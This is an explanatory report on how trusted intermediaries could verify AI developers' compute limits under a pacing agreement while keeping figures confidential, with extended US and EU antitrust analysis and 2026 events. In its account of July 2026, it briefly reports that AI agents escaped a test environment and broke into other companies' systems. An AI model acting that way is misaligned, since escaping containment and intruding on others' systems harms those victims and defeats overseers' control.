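# Verifying limits on AI compute through trusted intermediaries while keeping company data confidential

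## What has to be verified, and why the figures are confidential

In a pacing agreement, several AI developers commit to slowing the growth of AI capabilities, for instance by limiting the computing power each of them uses. Any party could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so each will want proof that the others are complying. But the figures that would prove this are trade secrets, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to exchange them even if all are willing. An intermediary can avoid this problem by receiving or inspecting each party's confidential figures and giving the others only an agreed finding, which in the simplest case is whether the company kept to the limit.

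The companies that matter most here are the handful of frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments face a similar problem when they consider treaties on AI, and much of the technical work on verification focuses on states.

### Compute, and why limits so often fall on it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. In training, the computer runs the model on vast numbers of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve later outputs. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. Both use the same specialised chips, often in the same buildings.

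Compute is the processing capacity that goes into either. Engineers count it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, use 24 million chip-hours and perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who knew the number of chips would still have to guess how close to top speed they ran.

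Anthropic, writing about American and Chinese AI in 2028, called compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes a fuller case for limiting it. Frontier training requires compute, and the amount it takes has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Chips are physical, so an inspector can count them and a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Few companies have enough chips to train frontier models, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The Board also judges that present techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to prove anything to another party, which is a reason to check compute rather than the models themselves.

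The Board also calls compute detectable. That can be true of large data centres, which are hard to hide, but what goes on inside them is easy to conceal. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, argued that from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. A limit on one use of compute therefore calls for evidence from within the firm, which makes confidentiality a problem.

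The line between training and inference also does not separate research from ordinary business. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. A model that writes research code is performing inference, so a cap on training alone would not limit that work. If AI systems eventually do all AI research, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly those systems find more efficient methods.

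### Three firms and one limit

Three hypothetical firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, used 800, 600 and 400 million chip-hours respectively on developing new capabilities in the first half of a year. This covers training runs, research experiments and AI agents doing research. The firms agree that each will use a quarter less in the second half, so their ceilings are 600, 450 and 300 million chip-hours. Compute for serving customers stays unlimited. Each firm knows only its own usage and ceiling.

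When the half-year ends, Alder, Birch and Cedar each want to know whether the other two kept to the agreement. Press releases would not settle this, because a firm that cheated would issue the same one as a firm that complied. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone loses ground. So the three firms hire an intermediary, which collects their figures, tests them, and tells all three that Alder and Birch kept the limit and Cedar did not. The intermediary does not disclose the figures themselves, 600, 450 and 300, to any rival.

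### Three separate reasons for secrecy

Birch could estimate the size of Alder's research effort from the total. With a weekly breakdown, it could also work out when a big training run began and roughly when the product built on it might appear. These are trade secrets, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an American law firm's guide for companies considering such a pact, lists trade secrets as a legal risk separate from antitrust. Ordinary contracts deal with much of this risk. Because a trade secret belongs to the firm, the firm may show it to an accountant or auditor who has promised to keep it confidential, or decide that it is not worth keeping secret.

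Under competition law, it would be dangerous for the three firms to open their books to one another even if all of them were willing. The books contain competitively sensitive information, meaning facts about output, capacity, costs or plans that would help a rival predict a firm's conduct. The slowdown is itself legally delicate because a court might see it as an agreement to restrict output, as Nicholas Felstead explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He considers it more defensible, though still not safe, for each firm to contract separately with a shared auditor than for the firms to bind themselves to one another. A confidentiality agreement among Alder, Birch and Cedar doesn't solve the problem of sharing figures, because it would still let rivals see them. Controlling what the intermediary releases does help, but its findings have to be too coarse for a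 rival to work out a firm's figures.

Verification can also make theft easier. To confirm that a training job used as much compute as the company claims, an intermediary may want to see the code, the data or the model's weights. Even if the intermediary is honest, thieves could steal this material from its servers if they are poorly defended. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or size of a party's computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Customers' privacy is also at risk, because inference records can contain what they typed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises this concern about storing such records for later checks.

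Promises of confidentiality do not prevent theft, so protection against it has to be technical. The records stay where they are, and the intermediary checks them there. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this a design rule. Only information that the parties have agreed on in advance comes out, and confidential data does not leave the monitored facility even in encrypted form. Some recent chips already support confidential computing, which isolates a computation from the people who operate the machine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such tools usable today, at limited scale, for computations of low sensitivity. It expects the most sensitive work to require a few years of intense effort and serious spending on data-centre security. A half-year total of chip-hours is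 presumably much less sensitive than a set of model weights, so an intermediary that only examines usage records could start well before one that has to rerun parts of a training job.

### Who needs to learn what

In verification, the firm that must show it complied is the prover, and the body that checks is the verifier. Two other groups depend on the result but take no part in the check.

| Role | Needs to learn | Can do without |
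|---|---|---|
| Reporting firm | The exact rules, what the intermediary will release, and the grounds for any finding against it | Its rivals' figures |
| Intermediary | The firm's figures, and enough of the underlying records to test them | Weights and research plans, unless a particular test requires them |
| Rival firms | Whether the firm kept the limit, how sure the intermediary is, and both soon enough to react | The figures, and the margin by which the firm passed or failed |
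| Government and public | How the checks work, whether the agreement is holding, and whether it is a cover for something else | Any single firm's figures, unless a regulator has legal power to demand them |

Alder, Birch and Cedar each fill two of these roles, reporting firm and rival. Alder, for example, would like the intermediary to be intrusive with Birch and Cedar but not with Alder itself. Since the same rules apply to all three, each firm has to ask for no more scrutiny than it can accept itself.

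The government has reason to want to know more than the result. Felstead favours a narrow legal route for safety agreements but insists on conditions that would stop it from sheltering ordinary collusion. An official who saw only whether each company had complied could not tell a safety agreement from collusion. Some companies may welcome government involvement. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, a report for Fortune, Beatrice Nolan (2026) wrote that the developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules.

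Finding an intermediary that everybody trusts is harder between states than between firms, because firms under one legal system can sue an intermediary that leaks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees the lack of a trusted body as a main reason to build verification into the chips. Expert opinion on that approach ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The Board also suggests that companies that rent out compute could act as intermediaries, much as banks already check their customers' identities. If Cedar rents its chips, the company renting them out has an independent record of the hours. But Google, for example, both rents out chips and trains frontier models, and Cedar would probably not accept a competitor as its inspector.

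### True, complete and within the limit

Suppose Cedar reports 290 million chip-hours for the second half of the year, under its ceiling of 300 million. The intermediary has to establish three things before it can announce that Cedar complied.

The intermediary must check that the figure Cedar reports is true, since Cedar's own machines may have logged 340 million chip-hours. Public regulation has not solved even this problem. Governance frameworks increasingly use a model's cumulative training compute to decide which models count as high-impact, yet, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out, enforcement relies on what developers report about themselves. Cedar could also claim that serving its customers took 50 million chip-hours more than it did, and use the difference for research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* classes such overstatement as a distinct attack, "inflated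 compute use". Because the ceiling depends on compute use in the first half of the year, Cedar could also raise it from 300 to 330 million by passing off its 400 million as 440 million. The intermediary must therefore also check a period that ended before anyone signed an agreement.

Verifiers also need to check that the figure is complete. Every entry in Cedar's report could be accurate while another 60 million chip-hours run in a foreign data centre that Cedar rents through a third company. This is undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that a party has not reported and that the checks therefore do not cover. Studying the declared records more closely will not reveal it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as chip sales, electricity use or employees. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model's total training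 FLOP, or the split between training and inference, gives little information about compliance and would not be enough on its own to guard against covert development. The post is mainly about agreements between states such as the US and China, which have far greater means of concealment than a company whose staff can resign and talk. Agreements between companies leave the same gap in the evidence, though the chance that someone exploits it may differ.

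Checking whether the figures meet the limit takes both arithmetic and classification. A computer can do the arithmetic without revealing the figures. An article in Lawfare describes the general technique, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other can confirm the result without seeing the data. This helps only if the data can be trusted, since a correct calculation on a false or incomplete record produces a false finding. Classification involves questions such as whether Cedar has used compute on a new capability when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. Three firms that agree on every number could still disagree about that, so they need to settle it when they draft the agreement.

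### How verified pacing became a practical matter in 2026

The techniques were being studied before any company had promised to use them. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

On 4 June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed for developers to verify one another's restraint, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Neither condition yet holds. According to the essay, well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and the parties would have to specify what triggers a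 pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The arms-control regimes that Anthropic cites as precedents took decades to build. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later employees of the leading AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks" the technical and governance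 tools for slowing AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Critics immediately objected that China would not wait, that the letter served incumbents, and that chief executives who want to slow down could simply do it. The last objection has some force against Amodei, who runs one of the companies, but less against the employees. It also does not refute the request itself, because a company that stops alone gains no way to check anyone else. It is harder to say how widely employees share the concern. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a count from the evening of publication, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

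In September came a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which he said need not follow in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. Amodei called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it unilaterally.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
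3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. Amodei was proposing something milder than the pause his company had floated in June. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described stopping or pausing AI development as both infeasible and undesirable. Pacing is harder to verify than a pause. An inspector who finds any frontier training at all has caught a breach of a pause, but detecting a breach of a limit on pace requires measuring how much training is done.

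By the time the sequel appeared, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The second step, which would include an agreement like that of Alder, Birch and Cedar, was less advanced. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that developers might jointly limit the amount of training compute, among other things. He conceded that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", and in a footnote he raised the possibility of government mediation or antitrust waivers.

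## What competition law lets rivals agree and tell each other

Alder, Birch and Cedar need a lawyer to tell them whether they, as competitors, may agree to use a quarter less compute on research, and whether each may then learn, even through an intermediary, if the others kept the agreement. Different cases govern these two questions. Most of the legal risk comes from the limit itself, and handling the information carefully does not make the limit lawful.

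### Whether rivals may agree on a limit

In the United States, the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that the firms agreed to fix a price, divide a market or restrict output, the court does not ask whether they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. Under the test the Supreme Court used in Ohio v. American Express (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a market. The defendants may then show that it benefits competition, and the plaintiff may reply that less restrictive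 means would have achieved the same benefit. Rule-of-reason cases are slow and expensive, but defendants usually win them.

Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two decisive for a pacing agreement. If a court classifies the agreement as a naked output restriction, one whose only purpose is to restrict production, the firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save it. Wording also matters, because a joint promise to slow down looks much worse to a judge than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. The research deal would be legally safer, but it contains no limit to verify.

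The three firms could object that chip-hours are an input, and that they remain free to sell their customers as much inference as they like. A judge might well reject this argument, because developers compete largely by releasing better models, and an agreement to do less research affects how soon those arrive. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats coordinated delays to releases and coordinated limits on capabilities as possible output restrictions. The US Justice Department brought a case about slower innovation in 1969, when it sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled the same year, so no court decided whether the agreement was illegal.

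Developers hoping for the rule of reason would probably cite NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could sell to television. The Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college football cannot exist unless the colleges agree on some rules, such as the size of the field. Developers could argue that safe frontier AI also requires rivals to agree. The analogy is weak, since one company can build and sell a model without anyone else's consent. The NCAA also lost, even under the rule of reason.

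National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) is a worse obstacle, because it concerns safety. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for the public. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous. He sees some room for a different result, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale.

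### Three versions of a coordinated pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed proposal for a pause among developers. Under their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers are told and stop working on similar models. They resume once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assessed the legal risk of several versions of this scheme.

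The antitrust risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, in response only to public pressure. Section 1 requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not amount to one. A formal contract among the developers carries the most risk, because they would be promising one another to cut back research and supply.

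In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead finds that the problem remains, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. But an independent auditor and tests that leave no room for discretion would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. He also suggests further research into whether such an auditor might count as a standard-setting body. Federal law guarantees that these bodies are judged under the rule of reason when they set standards.

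A compute limit could follow the same pattern. Alder, Birch and Cedar would each sign only with the intermediary, and each contract would state a fixed ceiling without mentioning the other firms. This removes the trigger that worried Felstead, but a court would still examine whether the firms had agreed among themselves. In Toys "R" Us v. FTC (2000), the retailer had separate understandings with several toymakers that they would keep certain products out of discount warehouse clubs. The appeals court upheld a finding that the toymakers had also agreed among themselves, since each had gone along on condition that its competitors did the same. Anthropic has publicly attached that kind of condition to slowing down. The condition makes commercial sense, but it would also help a plaintiff argue that the separate contracts were part of one agreement among the firms.

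Verification further strengthens the evidence of an agreement. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notifications and penalties for defection, also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The intermediary's contracts and half-yearly findings would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. Three firms with a vague, unverified understanding would be harder to sue, but they would have little reason to trust one another.

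### European law and the Irish beef case

Article 101 of the EU's main competition rules comes closer to mentioning compute limits explicitly, because its examples of forbidden agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". European law distinguishes agreements that restrict competition by object, meaning by their nature, from those that restrict it only in effect. For the first kind, the authority need not prove actual harm.

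The leading case on capacity concerns Irish beef processors, which had far more capacity than the country needed. In 2002 the ten main processors formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to reduce it by about a quarter. Some would leave the industry, scrap their plants and stay out of Irish beef processing for two years. Those that remained would compensate them by paying a levy on each animal they slaughtered. The processors said they were rescuing an industry in crisis, and an Irish court initially agreed. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that the arrangement restricted competition by object, whatever the processors' motives.

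Good motives can still matter at a later stage. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to it.
- The firms do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The exemption is available even for restrictions by object, so developers could present safety evidence that an American court applying the per se rule would refuse to hear. But they would have to prove all four conditions. Slower research is awkward to defend as technical progress, and an agreement among nearly all the frontier developers might fail the last condition unless they kept competing hard in other ways.

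The European Commission has also punished agreements about technology that involved no price-fixing. In 2021 it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. The companies had agreed on tank sizes for the cleaning fluid, and so avoided competing to clean better than the law required. Their agreement held back a safeguard, whereas a pacing agreement between AI developers would slow the technology that needs safeguards. That difference might help the developers get an exemption, but both kinds of agreement limit technical development.

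### What rivals may learn about one another

Even if the limit is lawful, the three firms can still break competition law by exchanging certain information, whether or not they agree on a price or quantity.

In United States v. Container Corporation (1969), eighteen companies that shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States told one another, on request, the last price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the companies had not agreed to charge the same prices, because sharing this information tended to stabilise prices in a concentrated market with a standard product.

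United States v. United States Gypsum (1978) is closer to a pacing agreement, since it involved rivals checking facts with one another. Plasterboard makers telephoned competitors to verify the low prices that customers said they had been offered. The makers argued that they had to do this to comply with a price discrimination law, which let a seller match a rival's offer. The Court rejected that argument. But it also said that exchanges of price information are not illegal per se and can make markets more competitive. The structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most in judging them.

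A later appeals court decision, Todd v. Exxon (2001), applied those factors to fourteen oil companies that had shared salary data, partly through a consultant. The court considered whether the data was current, specific to particular companies and available to the public. All three considerations weigh against sharing detailed compute figures, which are recent, secret and specific to a few identifiable firms.

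For almost thirty years, American companies had a numerical rule of thumb for sharing data more safely. In policy statements on health care, issued in 1993 and revised in 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met the zone's conditions, and companies in other industries adopted them too. The table applies these conditions to a published total of the three firms' compute, assuming that each firm used exactly as much as its ceiling allowed.

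| Condition for the safety zone | Total for Alder, Birch and Cedar |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Met, if the intermediary is independent |
| The data are more than three months old | Met only if the intermediary waits |
| At least five firms contribute to each statistic | Not met, with only three firms |
| No firm supplies more than 25% of a statistic, by weight | Not met: Alder supplies 44% and Birch 33% |
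| Recipients cannot identify any one firm's data | Doubtful, since each firm can subtract its own figure |

The Justice Department withdrew these statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Officials considered them outdated and too permissive, partly because modern software makes it possible to draw conclusions from data that once seemed safely old or aggregated. The agencies set no new numerical thresholds. The withdrawal did not make surveys that meet the old conditions illegal, but firms can no longer rely on an official promise of leniency. The old rule never covered pass-or-fail findings about named firms, which identify a firm by design but contain far less information than a price survey. If Birch learns only that Cedar kept to a ceiling for a period that has ended, it gains little it could use to set prices or time a release.

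Under its Horizontal Guidelines, revised in 2023, the European Commission may treat exchanges about current and future production capacity, or about future product characteristics, as restrictions by object. It considers genuinely aggregated data much less risky if recipients cannot easily recover any one company's figures. It also suggests that firms use trustees, independent outsiders who receive sensitive data and pass on only what a legitimate project needs. An intermediary for a compute limit could fill that role, but the Commission warns that competitors can also collude through a third party that passes information between them.

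### An intermediary does not cure an unlawful agreement

AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, did much of what a compute intermediary would do. It worked for producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics, who had divided their market by quota. AC-Treuhand collected their sales figures, calculated how far each had strayed from its quota and kept the secret agreement in its safe. The Commission fined it a symbolic €1,000 in 2003. In 2009 it fined AC-Treuhand €348,000 for similar services to makers of heat stabilisers, a type of plastic additive. AC-Treuhand argued that it did not sell chemicals and had only provided services under contract. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the fines, holding that a firm can be liable for knowingly helping a cartel even if it does not operate in the cartel's market.

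Confidentiality was no defence, because the quotas themselves were illegal. The intermediary hired by Alder, Birch and Cedar would therefore need its own legal advice on whether the limit is lawful before accepting the job.

In its case against Agri Stats, the US Justice Department objects to the information service itself. Agri Stats collects data from meat processors and sends them detailed reports on prices, costs and output that do not name the companies. In its September 2023 complaint, the department alleged that participating processors accounted for more than 90% of American chicken sales and could often work out which figures belonged to whom. It also alleged that Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to meat buyers, farmers and workers. In May 2024 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss the case. A compute intermediary could avoid most of the department's objections by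 releasing far less, perhaps only a one-word finding that Cedar complied.

Recent cases about pricing software have raised the same issue. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had colluded through shared software. The claim alleged that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying non-public data. A different appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in August 2025. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) takes the two results as a sign that the law is still uncertain. It also describes a settlement the Justice Department proposed in September that would stop the property manager Pinnacle from using software that bases rent recommendations on other landlords' sensitive data.

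Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds a common rule in the two hotel decisions: a claim can survive if the software pools competitors' non-public information, and fails if the software works on each client's data separately. The rule comes from cases about prices, but it suggests a cautious design for the three firms. The intermediary could compare Cedar's usage with Cedar's own ceiling, without combining Cedar's data with any other firm's. A shared cap on total industry compute would require pooling the firms' data.

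### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem when he proposed pacing in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the US government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, which would require a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not necessarily cover an agreement to limit compute. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

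By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Lehane and Amodei may therefore have been talking about different things.

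Current and former antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, collects their replies:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for work on safety. He offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.
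- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under the previous administration, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He also said that companies can make safe products without coordinating.
- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.

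These replies leave open whether a compute limit would be lawful. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies reassured companies that wanted to share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement would be a good template for sharing news of a dangerous flaw in a model. But it did not cover output, costs or strategic plans, and the Mondaq analysis lists training investment and the pace of innovation among the legally riskier subjects. Kanter's claim that safety cooperation is already legal does not cover a joint decision by rivals to do less research.

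New guidance could narrow the uncertainty. From 2000 until December 2024, the agencies had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These had their own safety zones, for example where the collaborators had no more than 20% of the market, or where at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. The leading AI developers could hardly have relied on these zones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Ferguson dissented when the FTC withdrew the guidelines, which may make him more open to guidance than to an exemption. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and in September Woodward said that the department was considering guidance on AI safety.

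Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe a planned arrangement, and the department may reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan. Alder, Birch and Cedar could submit their draft contracts, the rules for the ceilings and a sample of the intermediary's findings. They would have to apply before they begin, because the procedure covers only proposed conduct. A favourable letter would help a lot politically, but it would not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Courts can treat the agencies' views as persuasive but don't have to follow them.

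For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that is right, guidance could clarify how the law treats information sharing but could do little to protect an agreement to limit compute.

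On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action, Buist v. Anthropic, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google without waiting for guidance. They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss). The complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

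That last argument shows why companies hesitate to ask for permission, but it does not prove that they agreed on anything. Several executives publicly endorsing an idea is very different from companies signing a contract that sets ceilings and provides for an inspector. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove their loss. The Legal 500 describes a separate case about Google's search agreements in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims because they offered no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The Buist plaintiffs could likewise have to show which better models they would have had.

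The court has so far dealt with preliminary matters. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November a judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### If the law required the limit

The surest solution would be for a legislature to impose the limit. Felstead analyzes a version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme in which the law orders the pause, and concludes that developers who merely obey would not violate antitrust law. Their conduct would result from the statute rather than from an agreement.

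Government encouragement does not exempt an agreement between rivals from competition law. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to support petrol prices by saying that officials had known of it and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. European courts likewise excuse anticompetitive conduct only when the law leaves companies no choice. The government mediation that Amodei suggests would therefore not protect a compute limit by itself, and neither would a voluntary accord with the White House. However, developers may jointly lobby Congress for a binding limit, because American law generally protects such petitioning even when the proposed law would restrict competition.

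Congress could also leave the agreement voluntary and reduce the penalty. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not currently protect a pacing agreement. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow restrictions tied to specific safety risks, under a transparent and time-limited process that officials can review.

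Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports the attempt to attach the exemption to annual defence legislation. As described, the proposal would not authorise a joint limit on compute, and half-yearly compute figures do not obviously fit any of its categories.

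The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require developers of frontier models to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to independent verifiers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The version described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company obeying such an order would have a strong antitrust defence. But the power is meant for emergencies, and three firms could not use it to justify a routine cap they had chosen themselves.

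By November, Amodei had gone beyond asking for a waiver. In the sequel to his essay, he proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of development more broadly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, takes a similar approach and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

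## Choosing a limit that rivals need not monitor

A statute or contract that limits AI development must specify what is being limited. That choice largely determines how much a company must show the intermediary, and how much rivals can infer when the intermediary announces that the company complied. Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to cut the chip-hours they use for research by a quarter. They could instead have limited the number of chips they own, the share of their compute that goes to research, the age of the AI models that help with research, or the capability of the models that the research produces.

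### Caps on operations and on chips

An absolute cap sets a maximum number of chip-hours or FLOP for a period. To check compliance, an intermediary needs the firm's total for the restricted use, so it needs a way to meter research separately from customer service. Rivals learn more from the result if they know the cap. Suppose all three firms had accepted the same ceiling of 300 million chip-hours. Alder and Birch used far more than that before, so they would probably run close to the ceiling, and a finding that both complied would give Cedar a good estimate of each one's research compute. Under the quarter cut, everyone knows the formula, but only the firm and the intermediary know the resulting limit. However, the intermediary also has to check the firm's compute use in the earlier period.

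Capping each training run rather than the total would leave less to measure, but it would probably restrict little training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. About 29,000 of the chips described earlier would perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A company could also keep each run small and do more of them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore treats a cap on single runs as a backstop to a hard cap on total research compute. The post also proposes a progressive tax on research compute below the hard cap. The tax would require more disclosure, because an intermediary can report whether a company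 stayed under a cap with a yes or no, but a tax bill depends on the exact amount of compute, and a rival who saw the bill could calculate that amount.

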